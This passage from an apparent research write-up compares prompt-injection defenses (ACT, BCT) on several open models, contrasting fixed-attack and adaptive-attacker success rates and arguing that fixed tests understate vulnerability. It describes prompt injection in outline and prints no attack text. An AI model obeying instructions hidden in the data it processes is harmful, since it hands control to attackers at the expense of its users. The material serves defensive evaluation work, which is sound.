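The results are harder to explain away for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the model is processing. Here the fixed figure is the mean success rate over four attack types, and the adaptive figure is the share of examples on which at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

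| Prompt injection | No defense | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% → 100% | 39.3% → 37.0% | 27.6% → 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% → 96.3% | 0.7% → 59.3% | 2.5% → 94.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% → 100% | 0.2% → 63.0% | 1.0% → 80.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.9% → 100% | 2.0% → 96.3% | 3.1% → 98.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6% → 90.9% | 34.2% → 49.5% | 17.8% → 42.6% |

For ACT on Qwen3-8B, eight independent attempts at the fixed test's success rate of 0.7% would break about 5% of examples. The adaptive attacker broke 59.3%, which requires a mean success rate of at least 11% per attempt. A team that had relied on the fixed test would have stopped spending on prompt injection while most examples were still vulnerable.

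The fixed test also ranks the defenses incorrectly on GPT-OSS-20B, where BCT looks better until the attacker adapts. On Phi-4, BCT keeps its lead, but only by damaging the model, whose accuracy on ordinary tasks without an injection fell from 69.6% to 6.7%. Jailbreak training with ACT also lowered scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for BCT.

A worst-class ASR measured on fixed attacks is therefore best read as a lower bound. The adaptive figure is also a lower bound, because a trained attacker can be weak. Against BCT on Qwen3-1.7B, 40 adaptive attempts succeeded on fewer requests than the old jailbreaks did, and a real attacker could still use those jailbreaks. Taking the higher of the two rates for each class is a simple precaution. On GPT-OSS-20B this gives about 39% for ACT and 57% for BCT, so ACT still does better.

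Adaptive tests take too many attempts to run on every candidate allocation. Shah and colleagues used about 19,200 attempts to train each prompt-injection attacker, nearly twice the 10,000 examples in the hypothetical team's budget. A team can use fixed attacks to choose finalists and train new attackers only against those. Since the ranking can change under the new attackers, the finalists should include some close runners-up.
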